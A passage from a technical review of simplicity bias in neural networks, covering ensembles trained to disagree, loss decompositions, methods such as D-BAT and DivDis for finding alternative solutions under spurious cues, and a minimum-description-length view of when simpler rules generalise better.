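The gains from penalties don't show what a reward (a negative λ) would do. If accuracy changes smoothly with λ and a tiny penalty raises it, an equally tiny reward must lower it by about the same amount. But the experiments used sizeable penalties and reported the strengths that worked well. Accuracy could improve at λ = 2 even if it is flat around zero or has a second peak at a negative λ. Part of the gain may also come from effects that changing the sign would not reverse, such as the extra training on blended images.

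A reward for complexity is also much less specific than a penalty, because complex functions far outnumber simple ones and most of them are useless for any given task. A network could satisfy the reward by producing erratic outputs halfway between two photographs, where no test image falls, and its accuracy might hardly change. If accuracy did fall, the experiment would show that arbitrary complexity is harmful, which few people doubt. On the collages, the reward would be intended to make the network use the photographs, but the network could raise its effective degree just as well by responding more erratically to the digits.

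## Ensembles trained to disagree

An ensemble averages the predictions of several models. Researchers have rarely rewarded networks for complexity, but they have often rewarded an ensemble's members for disagreeing. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (2021) explains why disagreement might raise complexity. If ordinary training finds the simplest function that fits the data, a model that has to learn a different function must learn a more complex one.

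The members of an ordinary ensemble usually share an architecture and a training set, and differ only in their random initial weights and the order in which they see the data. Shah and colleagues found that these differences do not make the members diverse enough when the simplicity bias is strong. On artificial data with several equally simple cues, their ensembles used all the cues that their members had learned, and averaging improved accuracy. But when one unreliable cue was simpler than the rest, every member learned essentially the same class boundary, so averaging helped little.

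### Splitting the loss

Predictive diversity is how much the members' predictions differ. One way to measure it is to compare the loss of the averaged prediction with the average loss of the members:

ensemble loss = average member loss − predictive diversity.

Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct class. Their losses are −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and −ln 0.5 = 0.693, which average 0.399. The averaged probability is 0.7, with a loss of 0.357, so the diversity is 0.399 − 0.357 = 0.042. With squared error, diversity is the variance of the predictions around their mean. If the target is 11 and two members predict 8 and 12, the average member loss is (9 + 1)/2 = 5. The ensemble predicts 10 and has a loss of 1, so the diversity is 5 − 1 = 4.

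In the formula, more disagreement lowers the ensemble's loss if the members' own errors stay the same. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out that changes which increase diversity often alter those errors too, so the total loss can rise. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, prove similar decompositions for many loss functions and argue that diversity should be balanced against the members' errors rather than maximized.

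### Encouraging disagreement in small and large networks

Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test of this trade-off in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*. They trained 574 ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and ImageNet. Each ensemble had four networks, or three on ImageNet. The small networks were ResNet-8 and LeNet, and the large ones included ResNet-18, VGG-11, WideResNet and DenseNet.

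One of their training objectives uses the decomposition directly:

training loss = ensemble loss + (γ + 1) × predictive diversity.

At γ = 0 the training objective is the average member loss, so the members train as they would separately. Negative values of γ encourage disagreement and positive values discourage it. At γ = −1 the diversity term vanishes and only the loss of the averaged prediction remains, as if the members were parts of one large network.

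The other three methods add a separate reward for disagreement. The first rewards variance in the probabilities that members give to the correct class. The second compares each member with the average of the others, and the third compares all the members at once. Both comparisons use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much probability distributions differ.

Encouraging disagreement lowered accuracy in 61 percent of 134 large-network ensembles, made no significant difference in 29 percent and raised accuracy in 10 percent. It raised accuracy in 73 percent of 86 small-network ensembles. Abe and colleagues also give the results for each method:

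| What the method encourages | Small-network ensembles that improved | Large-network ensembles that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity as defined by the loss formula | 17 of 23 | 23 of 34 |
| Variance in the correct class's probability | 20 of 20 | 25 of 35 |
| Distance of each member from the others | 10 of 23 | 18 of 31 |
| Distance among all members at once | 16 of 20 | 17 of 34 |

A summary table in the appendix gives slightly different totals, with improvements in 66 of 85 small-network ensembles (78 percent). The percentages also depend on which values of γ the researchers tried, since each value counts as a separate ensemble. The contrast between small and large networks is much bigger than these discrepancies. However, comparing each member with the others hurt small networks about as often as it helped them.

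Discouraging disagreement had nearly the opposite effect. It lowered accuracy in 56 percent of 82 small-network ensembles, but about three quarters of the large-network ensembles were at least as accurate as before.

On ImageNet, an ensemble of three ResNet-18s reached 71.49 percent accuracy with standard training. Encouraging disagreement lowered accuracy to 71.10 percent at γ = −0.5 and 70.16 percent at γ = −0.9. Slightly discouraging it, with γ = 0.1, gave 71.37 percent. Abe and colleagues could not run enough repeats to estimate the margin of error, so only the drop at γ = −0.9 is large enough to take seriously.

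The CIFAR-10 ensembles showed the same trend on CIFAR-10.1, a mildly shifted test set, so disagreement did not make them more robust to this shift. However, CIFAR-10.1 has no deliberately spurious feature, so the test does not show whether disagreement would help a network that relies on a shortcut.

The pattern also appeared outside image classification. On tabular data about forest cover, encouraging disagreement consistently hurt networks with eight layers of 1,024 units and consistently helped those with two layers of 32 units. Networks with eight layers of 512 units improved with mild encouragement and got worse with more.

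### Why confident networks have more to lose

Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often a network is both confident and right. Four members that all give the correct class a probability of 0.99 cannot disagree more without at least one of them getting worse:

| Members' probabilities for the correct class | Diversity | Ensemble loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
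| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.30, 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.80 |

When one confident member drops to 0.60, the average member loss rises by about 0.125, and diversity offsets only about 0.02 of that. The ensemble still picks the correct class, and its accuracy would fall only if the members' probabilities changed more. In the last two rows, the members start out wrong or unsure, so one of them can differ from the rest by improving. Small networks make more such predictions.

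Creating disagreement only where the ensemble was wrong would avoid the problem, but this would require knowing in advance which predictions were wrong. Abe and colleagues found that most of the test images with increased disagreement were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. This was true for both small and large networks, but large networks had more correct, confident predictions to lose. Even on ImageNet, an ensemble of ResNet-50s made about 55 percent of its predictions with a confidence above 0.9, and about 95 percent of those were correct.

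If the explanation is right, large networks should tolerate disagreement when they are trained with squared error, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Abe and colleagues trained large WideResNets and DenseNets this way, and encouraging disagreement improved 12 of 16 ensembles. This is good evidence that size matters mainly through its effect on confidence. A test with label smoothing, which trains networks to be less confident, was less conclusive because smoothing reduced the accuracy loss from encouraging disagreement but did not eliminate it.

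### Disagreement that cancels out

Networks rewarded for disagreeing can also do so without learning anything different. Suppose two members both correctly predict 10. If one shifts to 5 and the other to 15, their average is still 10, but their diversity rises from 0 to 25. Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) call this learner collusion in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. At γ = −1 the shift does not increase the training loss, but the members' errors may no longer cancel on new data.

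Jeffares and colleagues found signs of collusion in regression ensembles trained on four tabular datasets. As γ approached −1, diversity rose sharply, often to well above the ensemble's error. Subtracting a separate constant from each member's predictions, with the constants chosen to keep the ensemble's average the same, typically removed about half the diversity. Dropping a few members at test time also harmed these ensembles much more than ordinary ones.

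They then compared separate training with γ = −1 on ImageNet, using eight architectures. Separate training won every time. These are three of the results:

| Members | Trained separately (%) | Trained at γ = −1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ResNet-18s | 68.10 | 62.74 |
| 3 DenseNets | 70.62 | 60.81 |
| 5 SqueezeNets | 56.25 | 42.69 |

On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the gap between training and test loss was also larger at γ = −1. The damage usually appeared only close to that value, so collusion probably does not explain all the losses that Abe and colleagues saw when they encouraged disagreement less strongly. Jeffares and colleagues prove that for γ below −1, the training loss has no lower limit, because members can keep increasing their disagreement faster than they worsen the average prediction. A negative Jacobian penalty has a similar flaw.

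### Larger networks disagree less

An ensemble can be made more diverse without making its members less accurate, for example by combining different architectures that are equally accurate. Abe and colleagues assembled 1,050 such mixed ensembles for CIFAR-10 and 427 for ImageNet from already trained networks. At a given level of member performance, mixed ensembles did slightly better than single-architecture ensembles. Choosing better members helped far more, even though better members made more similar predictions. The same was true on shifted data, including ImageNet images damaged by noise and blur.

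To isolate the effect of size, researchers trained ensembles of ResNets with between one-sixteenth and four times the usual width. The ensembles kept improving as their members got wider. Diversity rose at first but fell beyond a certain width, after which all further improvement came from better individual members. By contrast, the best random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, was also the most diverse.

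A theoretical result may explain why large networks gain less from diversity. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied models that fit only a final layer on top of fixed random features. They proved that when each model has more than enough features to fit its training data, an infinite ensemble computes the same function as one infinitely wide model. Finite ensembles quickly come to resemble a single model with the same total number of weights, so adding members does much the same as adding width. The proof does not cover networks that learn their own features.

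*When Are Two Scores Better Than One* (2026) studies ensembles of diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Increasing the spread of the initial weights made the members slightly more diverse but did not improve the ensembles. Ensembling improved image quality most when the members were weak and sometimes reduced it when they were strong.

### Whether disagreement raises complexity

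Abe and colleagues measured disagreement, not complexity, so their results are only indirect evidence about simplicity bias. An ensemble member can disagree more without computing a more complex function. For example, with two classes, dividing a network's logits by about 11 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.60. The network then disagrees with the confident members of the ensemble, but it still predicts the same class for every image as before. The accuracy losses could therefore come from predictions that became worse without becoming more complex.

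Direct measurements of the members' complexity seem to be scarce. The closest is a measurement of whole ensembles by Reeve and Brown (2018), in *Diversity and degrees of freedom in regression ensembles*. They use degrees of freedom, which is how strongly a model's predictions F(xₙ) on its training examples respond to changes in the labels yₙ:

df = Σ ∂F(xₙ)/∂yₙ.

Consider an ensemble of two members that each multiply a single input by an adjustable weight, where the two inputs are uncorrelated and vary equally. Reeve and Brown's general formula then reduces to

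df = 2 / (2 + γ).

Separate training (γ = 0) gives one degree of freedom, because averaging halves each member's influence. This rises to 1.33 at γ = −0.5 and to 2 at γ = −1, as in a single model with two free weights. Reeve and Brown prove that encouraging disagreement never reduces the degrees of freedom in ensembles with fixed features, and they call diversity a form of "inverse regularisation". They also prove that if the labels contain any noise, some γ above −1 gives a lower expected error than −1.

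In their experiments, test error typically fell at first as they encouraged more disagreement, then rose sharply near γ = −1. Teney and colleagues found a similar pattern with other interventions, where accuracy peaked at intermediate complexity. Degrees of freedom also rose steadily in ensembles of 30 small tanh networks, each with three to five layers of five units.

This is the best evidence that encouraging disagreement raises complexity, but it may not carry over to large networks. Complexity is measured here in degrees of freedom, and a network that fits every training label exactly has one degree of freedom per training example, whether the function it computes between those examples is smooth or erratic. The measure therefore cannot distinguish simple from complex solutions in the networks where simplicity bias matters most.

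Lu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Sharpness-diversity tradeoff*, measured the sharpness of individual ensemble members, which is how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights. They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18s with a method that seeks flat solutions, and varied its strength. Flatter members were more accurate on corrupted images but disagreed less, so the ensemble improved less on its average member. This would suggest that diverse members are more complex and individually less accurate only if sharpness tracked complexity, and sharpness is an unreliable guide even to generalization. The experiments also varied sharpness and observed the effect on diversity, not the reverse.

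SharpBalance trains each member for flatness only on the examples that the other members are most sensitive to. It was more accurate than ordinary and uniformly flat ensembles on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, and on corrupted versions of all three. Disagreement can therefore be useful when the members remain accurate.

Other methods try to make ensemble members use different information. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) defines simplicity bias as reliance on only a few directions in the input. Its ensembling method, OrthoP, trains diverse models and makes them more robust to random noise. Yunis tested what networks learned from the MNIST-CIFAR collages when they could not use earlier networks' strongest directions. A simple classifier identified the vehicle with 69.3 percent accuracy from the internal features of five late-round networks, compared with 65.1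 percent for five early-round networks. The late-round figure has a margin of error of 3.9 points, so this is weak evidence that the later networks represented the harder cue better.

### Newer methods

*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) notes that researchers still disagree about whether explicitly encouraging large networks to differ helps. Abe and colleagues surveyed earlier methods and found that those encouraging disagreement on the training data raised accuracy by less than two percentage points, if at all. Some methods that used additional data, such as unlabelled images from a shifted source, gained more.

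*NeuroTrails* (2025) reports that a network that splits into separate, sparsely connected heads after some shared layers was more accurate than a full ensemble. Greater disagreement does not explain the gain, because the heads of the most accurate version gave conflicting predictions on 14.6 percent of test examples, compared with 15.4 percent for the full ensemble and up to 16.0 percent for less accurate versions.

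Methods that diversify internal features instead of predictions have had more success. In *Enhancing Time Series Classification with Diversity-Driven Neural Network Ensembles*, Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues (2026) trained ensembles of LITE, a small network for classifying sequences of measurements. They trained the members one after another and penalized each for producing features similar to those of earlier members. LITE already classified every training example correctly on most of their datasets, which left few errors for a method based on predictions to work with.

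On BirdChicken, a dataset of bird and chicken outlines, the method raised an ensemble's accuracy from 90 to 100 percent. The test set has only 20 examples, so the gain is two more correct answers. Across 128 datasets, the method was about as accurate as a standard ensemble of five LITE networks but used fewer members.

Yunis found a larger benefit on shifted data. The work built on a 2023 finding by Zhang and Bottou that an ensemble and a single larger network can be about equally accurate on familiar data, while the ensemble's features are much more useful for a related task. Yunis trained ensembles of ten image networks with a penalty on similarity between their features, measured by centred kernel alignment, which compares which examples each network represents as alike. A simple classifier trained on the ensemble's features for a shifted task reached 35.7 percent accuracy, compared with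 29.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble.

The gain did not extend to language models. Yunis tried several versions of the feature penalty, and none beat ordinary ensembles at predicting text from a different source. Encouraging the models' predictions to differ had no significant effect, and neither did giving more weight to tokens that earlier models had predicted badly.

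## Searching for alternative solutions when cues are spurious

Encouraging disagreement usually makes ensembles of large networks less accurate if ordinary training has already found a good solution. But if ordinary training has produced a network that relies on a spurious feature, a network that fits the same data differently may do better on shifted data. Several methods therefore train a set of different models and then pick one. Most of these models can be bad, as long as the set contains a good one and someone can identify it.

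### Separating input gradients

In *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues trained up to 96 classifiers in parallel on the same data. A regularizer penalizes pairs of classifiers that respond to the same changes in the input:

total loss = Σ (classification loss of model i) + λ × Σ gᵢ(x) · gⱼ(x).

Here gᵢ(x) is the gradient of model i's highest class score with respect to the input, and the second sum runs over all pairs of models and all training examples. The dot product is 1 if two models both have gradient (1, 0), because both respond only to the first input coordinate, and 0 if their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), because they respond to different coordinates. The training labels fix the models' outputs at the training examples, but the outputs of models with different gradients diverge as the inputs move away from those examples.

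Teney and colleagues tested the method on collages of four images: an MNIST digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. In training, any one of the four was enough to predict the label. Each test set randomized three of them, so only the remaining one still predicted the label. Chance accuracy is 50 percent.

| Informative image | Network trained on that cue alone (%) | Best of 32 ordinary networks (%) | Best of 32 with separated gradients (%) |
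|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 99.7 | 99.7 | 95.6 |
| House number | 89.7 | 50.0 | 81.8 |
| Clothing | 77.4 | 51.2 | 69.2 |
| Photograph | 68.7 | 50.1 | 61.1 |

All the ordinary networks relied on the digit, and a Jacobian penalty did not change that. With separated gradients, each network tended to specialize in one cue. The network that did best on house numbers scored 79.3 percent on them but only 51.0 percent when the digit was the informative image. It would probably be much less accurate than an ordinary network on familiar collages, because it does not rely on the easiest cue.

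Teney and colleagues expect this kind of loss on familiar data. If most birds in a dataset appear against a blue sky, a model that relies on the color blue may recognize them more reliably than one that relies on their shape, since shapes are often ambiguous. The shape-based model is better only when the backgrounds change.

### Why the alternatives tend to be less simple

A model forced away from the simplest solution is not necessarily more complex, since another solution could be equally simple. Teney and colleagues define simplicity by the number of straight pieces that a class boundary needs, but they did not measure the complexity of the models they trained.

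Their results on photographs of human activities are hard to explain by complexity alone. The training set shows each activity in one kind of place, such as climbing on rock, and the test set shows it in another, such as climbing on ice. They trained 64 classifiers on features from a pretrained ResNet-50.

| Training method | Average model (%) | All 64 combined (%) | Best model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
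| Ordinary | 62.0 | 63.1 | 64.9 |
| Jacobian penalty | 63.7 | 64.5 | 67.0 |
| Separated gradients | 64.4 | 66.1 | 67.1 |

Greater diversity alone might produce as many worse models as better ones. Because average performance rose, Teney and colleagues concluded that more complex models happen to suit this dataset. But the Jacobian penalty, which favours less sensitive functions, produced an equally good best model. The diversity penalty can also lower sensitivity, because halving both gradients cuts their dot product to a quarter. Teney and colleagues acknowledge this side effect and found that it helped, so part of the gain may come from smoother functions.

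They also tested the method on PACS, which contains seven kinds of object in four visual styles. They trained on three styles and tested on the fourth. Separating the gradients raised the average accuracy of the best model from 82.9 to 84.2 percent, and that of a randomly chosen model from 82.0 to 82.9 percent. Accuracy on the new style varied far more between these models than between ordinarily trained ones, and some did worse than the ordinary models. The best model gained 2.4 percentage points on cartoons and nothing on photographs.

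### Forcing disagreement on unlabelled data

Two other methods compare the models' predictions on a second set of images, which need no labels. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, introduced D-BAT, which trains one model in the ordinary way and then a second that must disagree with it on the unlabelled images. For a yes/no task, the second model minimizes

classification loss + α × Σ −ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂],

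where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities of "yes" for an unlabelled image. If both are 0.9, the bracket is 0.18 and the penalty is 1.71. If the second model switches to 0.1, the bracket rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to 0.20.

The unlabelled images have to combine the cues in new ways. Suppose every 1 in the training set is pink and every 5 is orange, while the unlabelled digits have random colours. If the second model also relied on colour, it would agree with the first on the unlabelled digits, so it has to use shape. Pagliardini and colleagues prove this for a simplified case with two yes/no features. They warn that the method fails if telling the unlabelled images from the training images is easier than learning a new feature. The second model could then give the same answers as the first on images that look like the training set and the opposite answers on the rest.

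Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced DivDis, which trains several output layers, or heads, on top of one shared network. Its loss is

Σ classification loss + λ₁ × Σ mutual information + λ₂ × Σ imbalance.

Mutual information measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. Suppose two heads each predict "yes" for half of the unlabelled images. Their mutual information is ln 2, or 0.69, whether they always agree or always disagree, because in both cases one prediction determines the other. It is zero if they agree on a random half of the images. Lee and colleagues preferred this measure to plain disagreement because a head that reverses another's predictions scores no better than one that copies them. The imbalance term keeps each head's mix of predictions close to an expected mix, so that no head gives every unlabelled image the same label.

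### Gains on shifted data

Pagliardini and colleagues compared ordinary training with the better of two D-BAT models on six datasets. In the first three, a simple spurious feature matched the label in every training image. These are the accuracies on shifted data when the unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images:

| Dataset | Ordinary training (%) | Better D-BAT model (%) |
|---|---|---|
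| Coloured digits | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| Digit joined to clothing | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| Digit joined to vehicle | 50.0 | 73.3 |
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in a new visual style) | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue from a new hospital) | 80.3 | 93.1 |

The gains were largest where ordinary training relied entirely on the wrong cue. The difference on Office-Home was within the margin of error. The choice of unlabelled images also mattered. Accuracy on the vehicles fell from 73.3 to 58.0 percent when the unlabelled images showed neither cars nor trucks. On Camelyon17, accuracy was 88.8 percent when the unlabelled images came from a different hospital than the test images.

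D-BAT probably reduces accuracy slightly on familiar data. In a separate experiment, Pagliardini and colleagues trained ensembles of four networks on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and used the other five classes as unlabelled data. They found that D-BAT ensembles reached 91.2 percent accuracy, compared with 92 percent for ordinary ones, but they reported no margin of error for this difference.

Lee and colleagues made Waterbirds harder by removing every training image in which the background did not match the bird. The better of two DivDis heads reached 82.4 percent worst-group accuracy, compared with 34.8 percent for an ordinary ensemble and 33.4 percent for separated gradients. The separated-gradients result comes from only two models, whereas Teney and colleagues used at least eight.

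DivDis did much worse on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which gender is a spurious cue for hair colour. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent. An older method, Just Train Twice, reached 81.1 percent when Lee and colleagues tuned it with labels for each combination of gender and hair colour, but 40.6 percent when they tuned it for average accuracy.

### Choosing a model

Someone still has to choose among the models, and that requires some information about the shifted data or the task. If a spurious feature always matches the label in training, new labelled images from the same source cannot show which model uses the right feature.

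Teney and colleagues used the test labels to pick the best model, so their results are an upper limit on what a practical selection method could achieve. Selection also produces some gain by luck. On the activity photographs, the best of 64 ordinary models scored 2.9 percentage points above the average. The gain was not just luck on one test set, however, because the model that did best on PACS also beat the ordinary models on another dataset, with no further selection. It scored 79.7 at detecting horses and people, compared with 74.6 for the best ordinary model, where chance is 50 and a perfect score is 100.

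Pagliardini and colleagues chose between D-BAT's two models by validation accuracy. In the datasets where the spurious feature always matched the label during training, the validation set presumably included some images where it didn't.

DivDis needs very few labels because it uses them only for the examples on which its heads disagree most. Lee and colleagues used 16 by default, and a single label was enough on the MNIST-CIFAR collages. On the harder versions of Waterbirds and CelebA, DivDis with four labels outperformed two ways of retraining an ordinary network with 128 labels. A person can also choose a head without any labels from the shifted data by looking at maps of which part of the image each head uses, but only if they already know which part should matter.

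### When the second model learns the opposite

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that both methods depend heavily on the unlabelled data. They describe the data by its spurious ratio, the share of unlabelled examples for which the spurious rule gives the right answer.

The simplest example uses points in a square and classifiers that divide it with a straight line through the centre. The correct answer is "yes" in the right half, and the spurious rule gives "yes" in the lower half. The training points lie only in the upper left and lower right quarters, where the two rules agree. The first model learns the spurious rule.

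| Quarter of the square | Correct answer | First model | D-BAT's second model, ratio 0 | D-BAT's second model, ratio 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper left (training) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lower right (training) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Upper right | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Lower left | No | Yes | No | No |

At a ratio of 0, all the unlabelled points lie where the spurious rule is wrong. The second model can disagree with the first on all of them and still fit the training data, and the only line that does both is the correct rule. At a ratio of 0.5, the unlabelled points fill the whole square. To disagree on all of them, the second model must reverse the first, so it gets every training point wrong.

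The proof assumes the classifiers are completely certain, so agreeing on a single unlabelled point incurs an infinite penalty. Cross-entropy would also give a training error an infinite penalty, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof. With real linear classifiers and a strong enough disagreement penalty, the second model became the opposite of the first. Small neural networks also misclassified training points at ratios of 0.25 and 0.5.

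Benoit and colleagues also tested a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another. It found the correct rule at a ratio of 0.5, because the correct and spurious rules agree on exactly half of the square. At a ratio of 0, it learned a diagonal line, which fits the training data but is right on only half of the other two quarters.

The reversed model is as simple as the first, since both are single straight lines. A model can therefore disagree completely with the default without being more complex.

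On the MNIST-CIFAR collages, D-BAT again did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Moving a method away from its best ratio lowered accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, and adjusting the strength of the disagreement penalty did not recover the lost accuracy. The effect was smaller on a version of CelebA in which gender always matched hair colour in training. D-BAT's accuracy was 84.6 percent at a ratio of 0 and 82.8 percent at 0.5, while sequential DivDis scored 84.8 and 86.1 percent. At a ratio of 1, where the unlabelled data cannot expose the spurious cue, D-BAT fell to 74.6 percent and sequential DivDis to 73.2 percent.

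### Diversity needs a suitable network

Benoit and colleagues prove that disagreement alone guarantees very little. For some sets of N unlabelled examples, 2N − 1 functions can each disagree with every other on at least half of the examples, while none is right on more than half. With two examples whose correct answers are "yes, yes", the three functions "no, no", "yes, no" and "no, yes" meet this condition. Success therefore depends on the network's inductive bias, which has to favour useful alternatives over useless ones.

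To see how much this matters, they ran both methods with ten combinations of architecture and pretraining. The table shows some of the results on shifted data, as worst-group accuracy for the harder Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home. The ordinary model is also D-BAT's first model.

| Dataset | Network and pretraining | Ordinary model (%) | D-BAT's second model (%) | Best DivDis head (%) |
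|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| Waterbirds | ViT, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, MoCo-v2 (no labels) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| Waterbirds | ViT, no pretraining | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| Office-Home | ViT, ImageNet labels | 75.9 | 79.2 | 70.7 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 58.3 | 58.2 | 55.9 |
| Office-Home | ViT, DINO (no labels) | 55.5 | 61.6 | 10.3 |

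Replacing the best network with the second-best lowered accuracy by roughly 10 to 20 points. DivDis's accuracy on Waterbirds, for example, fell from 70.5 to 49.4 percent. No single network was best on both datasets, and ImageNet accuracy was a poor predictor of which one would work.

D-BAT's second model was less accurate than the first in only three of the 20 comparisons, and each of those differences was within the margin of error. DivDis was riskier, since on Office-Home even its best head was less accurate than an ordinarily trained model for seven of the ten networks. Office-Home has no planted spurious cue, so there is less to correct in the default solution.

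The best network also depends on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a CIFAR-10 training set in which the correct labels matched two misleading rules. A fully connected network tends to learn one of these rules, and a ResNet-18 the other. When the unlabelled images contradicted the first rule, D-BAT reached 89.2 percent with the fully connected network and 56.7 percent with the ResNet. When they contradicted the second rule, the scores were 55.4 and 77.0 percent. D-BAT worked well only when the unlabelled images contradicted the rule its first model had learned.

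The alternatives that D-BAT and DivDis find are also functions that the network learns consistently. Benoit and colleagues labelled Waterbirds images with each method's function, trained pairs of new networks on those labels, and measured how often each pair agreed on other images. The pairs agreed on 89 percent of images for D-BAT's function and 91 percent for DivDis's, compared with 84 percent for the correct labels and 55 percent for random ones. Both methods therefore still depend on the network's inductive bias after rejecting the solution it learns first.

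### Adding more models

Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from training more than two models. They tried up to five, using the second-best network for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds, D-BAT's second model had a worst-group accuracy of 57.1 percent, while the next three scored between 44.5 and 45.5 percent. On Office-Home, the best D-BAT model improved only from 61.9 to 62.6 percent. DivDis got worse with many more heads, up to 64, apparently because its diversity loss became hard to optimize.

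Training more models did help on Teney and colleagues' four-part collages, where the best accuracy on the photograph rose from 55.8 percent with eight models to 61.7 percent with 96. The larger set may have helped because those collages contain three easier cues that some models can rely on, leaving others to learn the photograph. Training the models one after another did not work with separated gradients, because each new model would switch to another pixel of the digit.

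### Graphs and test-time adaptation

*DIVE* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to graphs, such as molecules represented as atoms joined by bonds. A model that predicts whether a molecule dissolves in water may rely on the molecule's rings, although polar groups of atoms determine solubility. DIVE trains several models that each select part of the graph, and penalizes them for selecting overlapping parts. It needs no unlabelled shifted data during training and chooses a model by validation accuracy. Sun and colleagues report improvements over existing methods on five datasets.

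*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (Shamsi, Guo and colleagues, July 2026) proposes averaging alternative solutions instead of choosing one. It studies models that keep adjusting to unlabelled test images, usually by making their predictions more confident. Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy here. The researchers ran an existing method, DeYO, with five random seeds on images with strong zoom blur. The final entropy, which measures uncertainty, was between 0.241 and 0.249 in every run, but accuracy ranged from 32.9 to 45.1 percent.

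Shamsi and colleagues adapt several copies of the model's normalization layers, use a penalty to keep the copies different, and average their predictions. They tested a vision transformer on ImageNet images with 15 kinds of severe corruption, adapting to one image at a time.

| Method | Average accuracy (%) | Accuracy on zoom blur (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9 | 27.1 |
| DeYO, one model | 60.6 | 38.4 |
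| Several copies, no diversity penalty | 62.2 | 47.2 |
| Several copies with separated gradients | 63.1 | 50.7 |
| Several copies with different predictions | 63.4 | 54.8 |

Averaging alone accounts for more than half of the improvement over DeYO, and the diversity penalties add about one percentage point. Shamsi and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to a weaker simplicity bias, but they did not measure the complexity of the adapted models. About two fifths of the best version's gain comes from zoom blur, where single runs were unstable, so much of that gain may come from averaging out bad runs.

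## Theories of when the simpler solution is the more accurate one

Steering a network away from its first solution helps when that solution relies on a spurious feature, and can reduce accuracy when it does not. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as data compression and finds that whether the simpler solution is better depends on the amount of training data. *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the simplest rule that fits is the right one, and calculates how much data a learner needs to find it.

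### Learning as compression

Suppose two people have the same set of images, but only one of them has the labels. That person can send the labels by describing a rule that predicts them and then correcting the rule's mistakes. The minimum description length principle favours the rule that makes the whole message shortest:

total bits = L(p) + Σ −log₂ p(y | x),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule p, and p(y | x) is the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. A label with a probability of 1/2 costs one bit, and a label with a probability near 1 costs almost nothing. The description is a fixed cost, while the cost of the corrections grows with the number of examples.

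A simple rule might need 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct its errors, while a complex rule might need 1,000 bits and 0.1 bits per example. The totals for N examples are equal when 100 + 0.5N = 1,000 + 0.1N, which gives N = 900 / 0.4 = 2,250.

| Examples | Simple rule (bits) | Complex rule (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 1,050 |
| 2,250 | 1,225 | 1,225 |
| 10,000 | 5,100 | 2,000 |

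Forcing a switch to the complex rule at 500 examples adds 700 bits, because the complex rule takes 900 more bits to describe and saves only 200 bits of corrections.

The complex rule makes fewer mistakes than the simple one, despite the extra 700 bits. For yes/no labels, the simple rule's 0.5 bits per example correspond to an error rate of about 11 percent, and the complex rule's 0.1 bits to about 1.3 percent. A network given the exact complex rule would therefore be about ten percentage points more accurate on familiar data. But that rule is hard to find, because 500 yes/no labels carry at most 500 bits of information, too little to single out one 1,000-bit rule among all the others. An intervention that raises complexity does not supply the missing information, so the network would probably learn some other complex rule that happens to fit.

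### Measuring the length of a rule

Marty and colleagues estimate the length of a rule from how quickly a network learns it, a method called prequential coding. They train a network on a few examples, measure its loss on the next block, add that block to the training set and train again from scratch. The length of the final rule is the total extra loss along the way:

L(p) ≈ Σ (loss on example i after training on earlier examples − final network's loss on example i).

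If the loss is 1 bit for the first 100 examples, 0.6 for the next 100, 0.3 for the next 200 and 0.1 from then on, the length is 90 + 50 + 40 = 180 bits.

A rule is therefore simple if this kind of network can learn it from few examples. Because the measure depends on the network, it cannot explain why networks find some rules easier than others. But the theory can still be tested. Marty and colleagues measure learning curves on datasets where only one kind of cue is informative, then use those curves to predict which cue a network will rely on when several compete.

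### Coloured and watermarked digits

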